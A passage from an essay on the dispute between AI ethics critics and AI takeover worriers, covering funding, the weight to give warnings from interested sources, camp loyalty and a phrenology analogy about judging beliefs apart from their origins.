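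Money could explain who gets heard. DAIR links to reports on the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin's $665 million donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. DAIR began that year with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Maréchal said effective altruists were spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which gave people in Washington a motive to find them convincing. Funding probably affects how many people work on each problem more than it affects what the best-known critics believe. Gebru, for example, lost a well-paid job at Google in a dispute over "Stochastic Parrots".

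A critic can also have good reason to give a warning less weight when its source benefits from it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real. A company that benefits from alarming publicity would warn about it 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it was real, so the company's warning should leave her estimate at 10 per cent. An independent laboratory would give the same warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger was real, but only 30 per cent of the time if it wasn't. The laboratory's warning should raise her estimate to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent.

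Camp identity explains some dismissals that distrust of companies doesn't. If distrust were the whole explanation, critics would pay more attention to people with nothing to sell. Some do, such as Khlaaf, who asked for independent tests of Mythos, though it is less clear how much the results changed her view. But Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Hanna still described him and Bengio as having "gotten lost in the sauce". Bender suggested that Sanders, who doesn't sell AI either, had fallen for the idea that he could be the hero who saves humanity. Bender and Hanna themselves have a book to sell, and if wanting to be a hero is enough to discredit a speaker, hardly anyone who campaigns for anything can be trusted.

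### Where a belief comes from

A belief may be true even if loyalty to a camp led someone to it, as Gieryn's account of phrenology shows. Phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The city's anatomists kept them out of lecture halls and scientific societies, and had selfish reasons to do so, because phrenology threatened their authority and might have set the Church against science. The anatomists' motives did not make phrenology right. When the philosopher William Hamilton measured brains and found the opposite of what phrenology predicted, its champion George Combe answered that it was only an "estimative" science.

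The anatomists' side wasn't right about everything either. Phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, taught that the brain is the organ of the mind, and scientists later brought some of his ideas into respectable psychology without accepting the phrenologists themselves. They could do this because they judged the ideas separately from the people who held them.

The same applies to Gebru and Torres's history of AGI. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers routinely use to look for racial bias in software. The fear of takeover also did not begin with the movements in the TESCREAL list. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of machine dominance closer, which he gave decades before effective altruism or longtermism were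 named.

The origin of a belief does matter if people would hold the belief whether or not it was true, because then their holding it isn't evidence for it. The critic in the invented example ignores the company's warning for this reason, but that leaves her estimate at 10 per cent. To go lower, she would need evidence about the danger itself. Similarly, if Bender rejected takeover only out of loyalty, her opinion would stop counting as evidence against it, but takeover would be no more likely than before.
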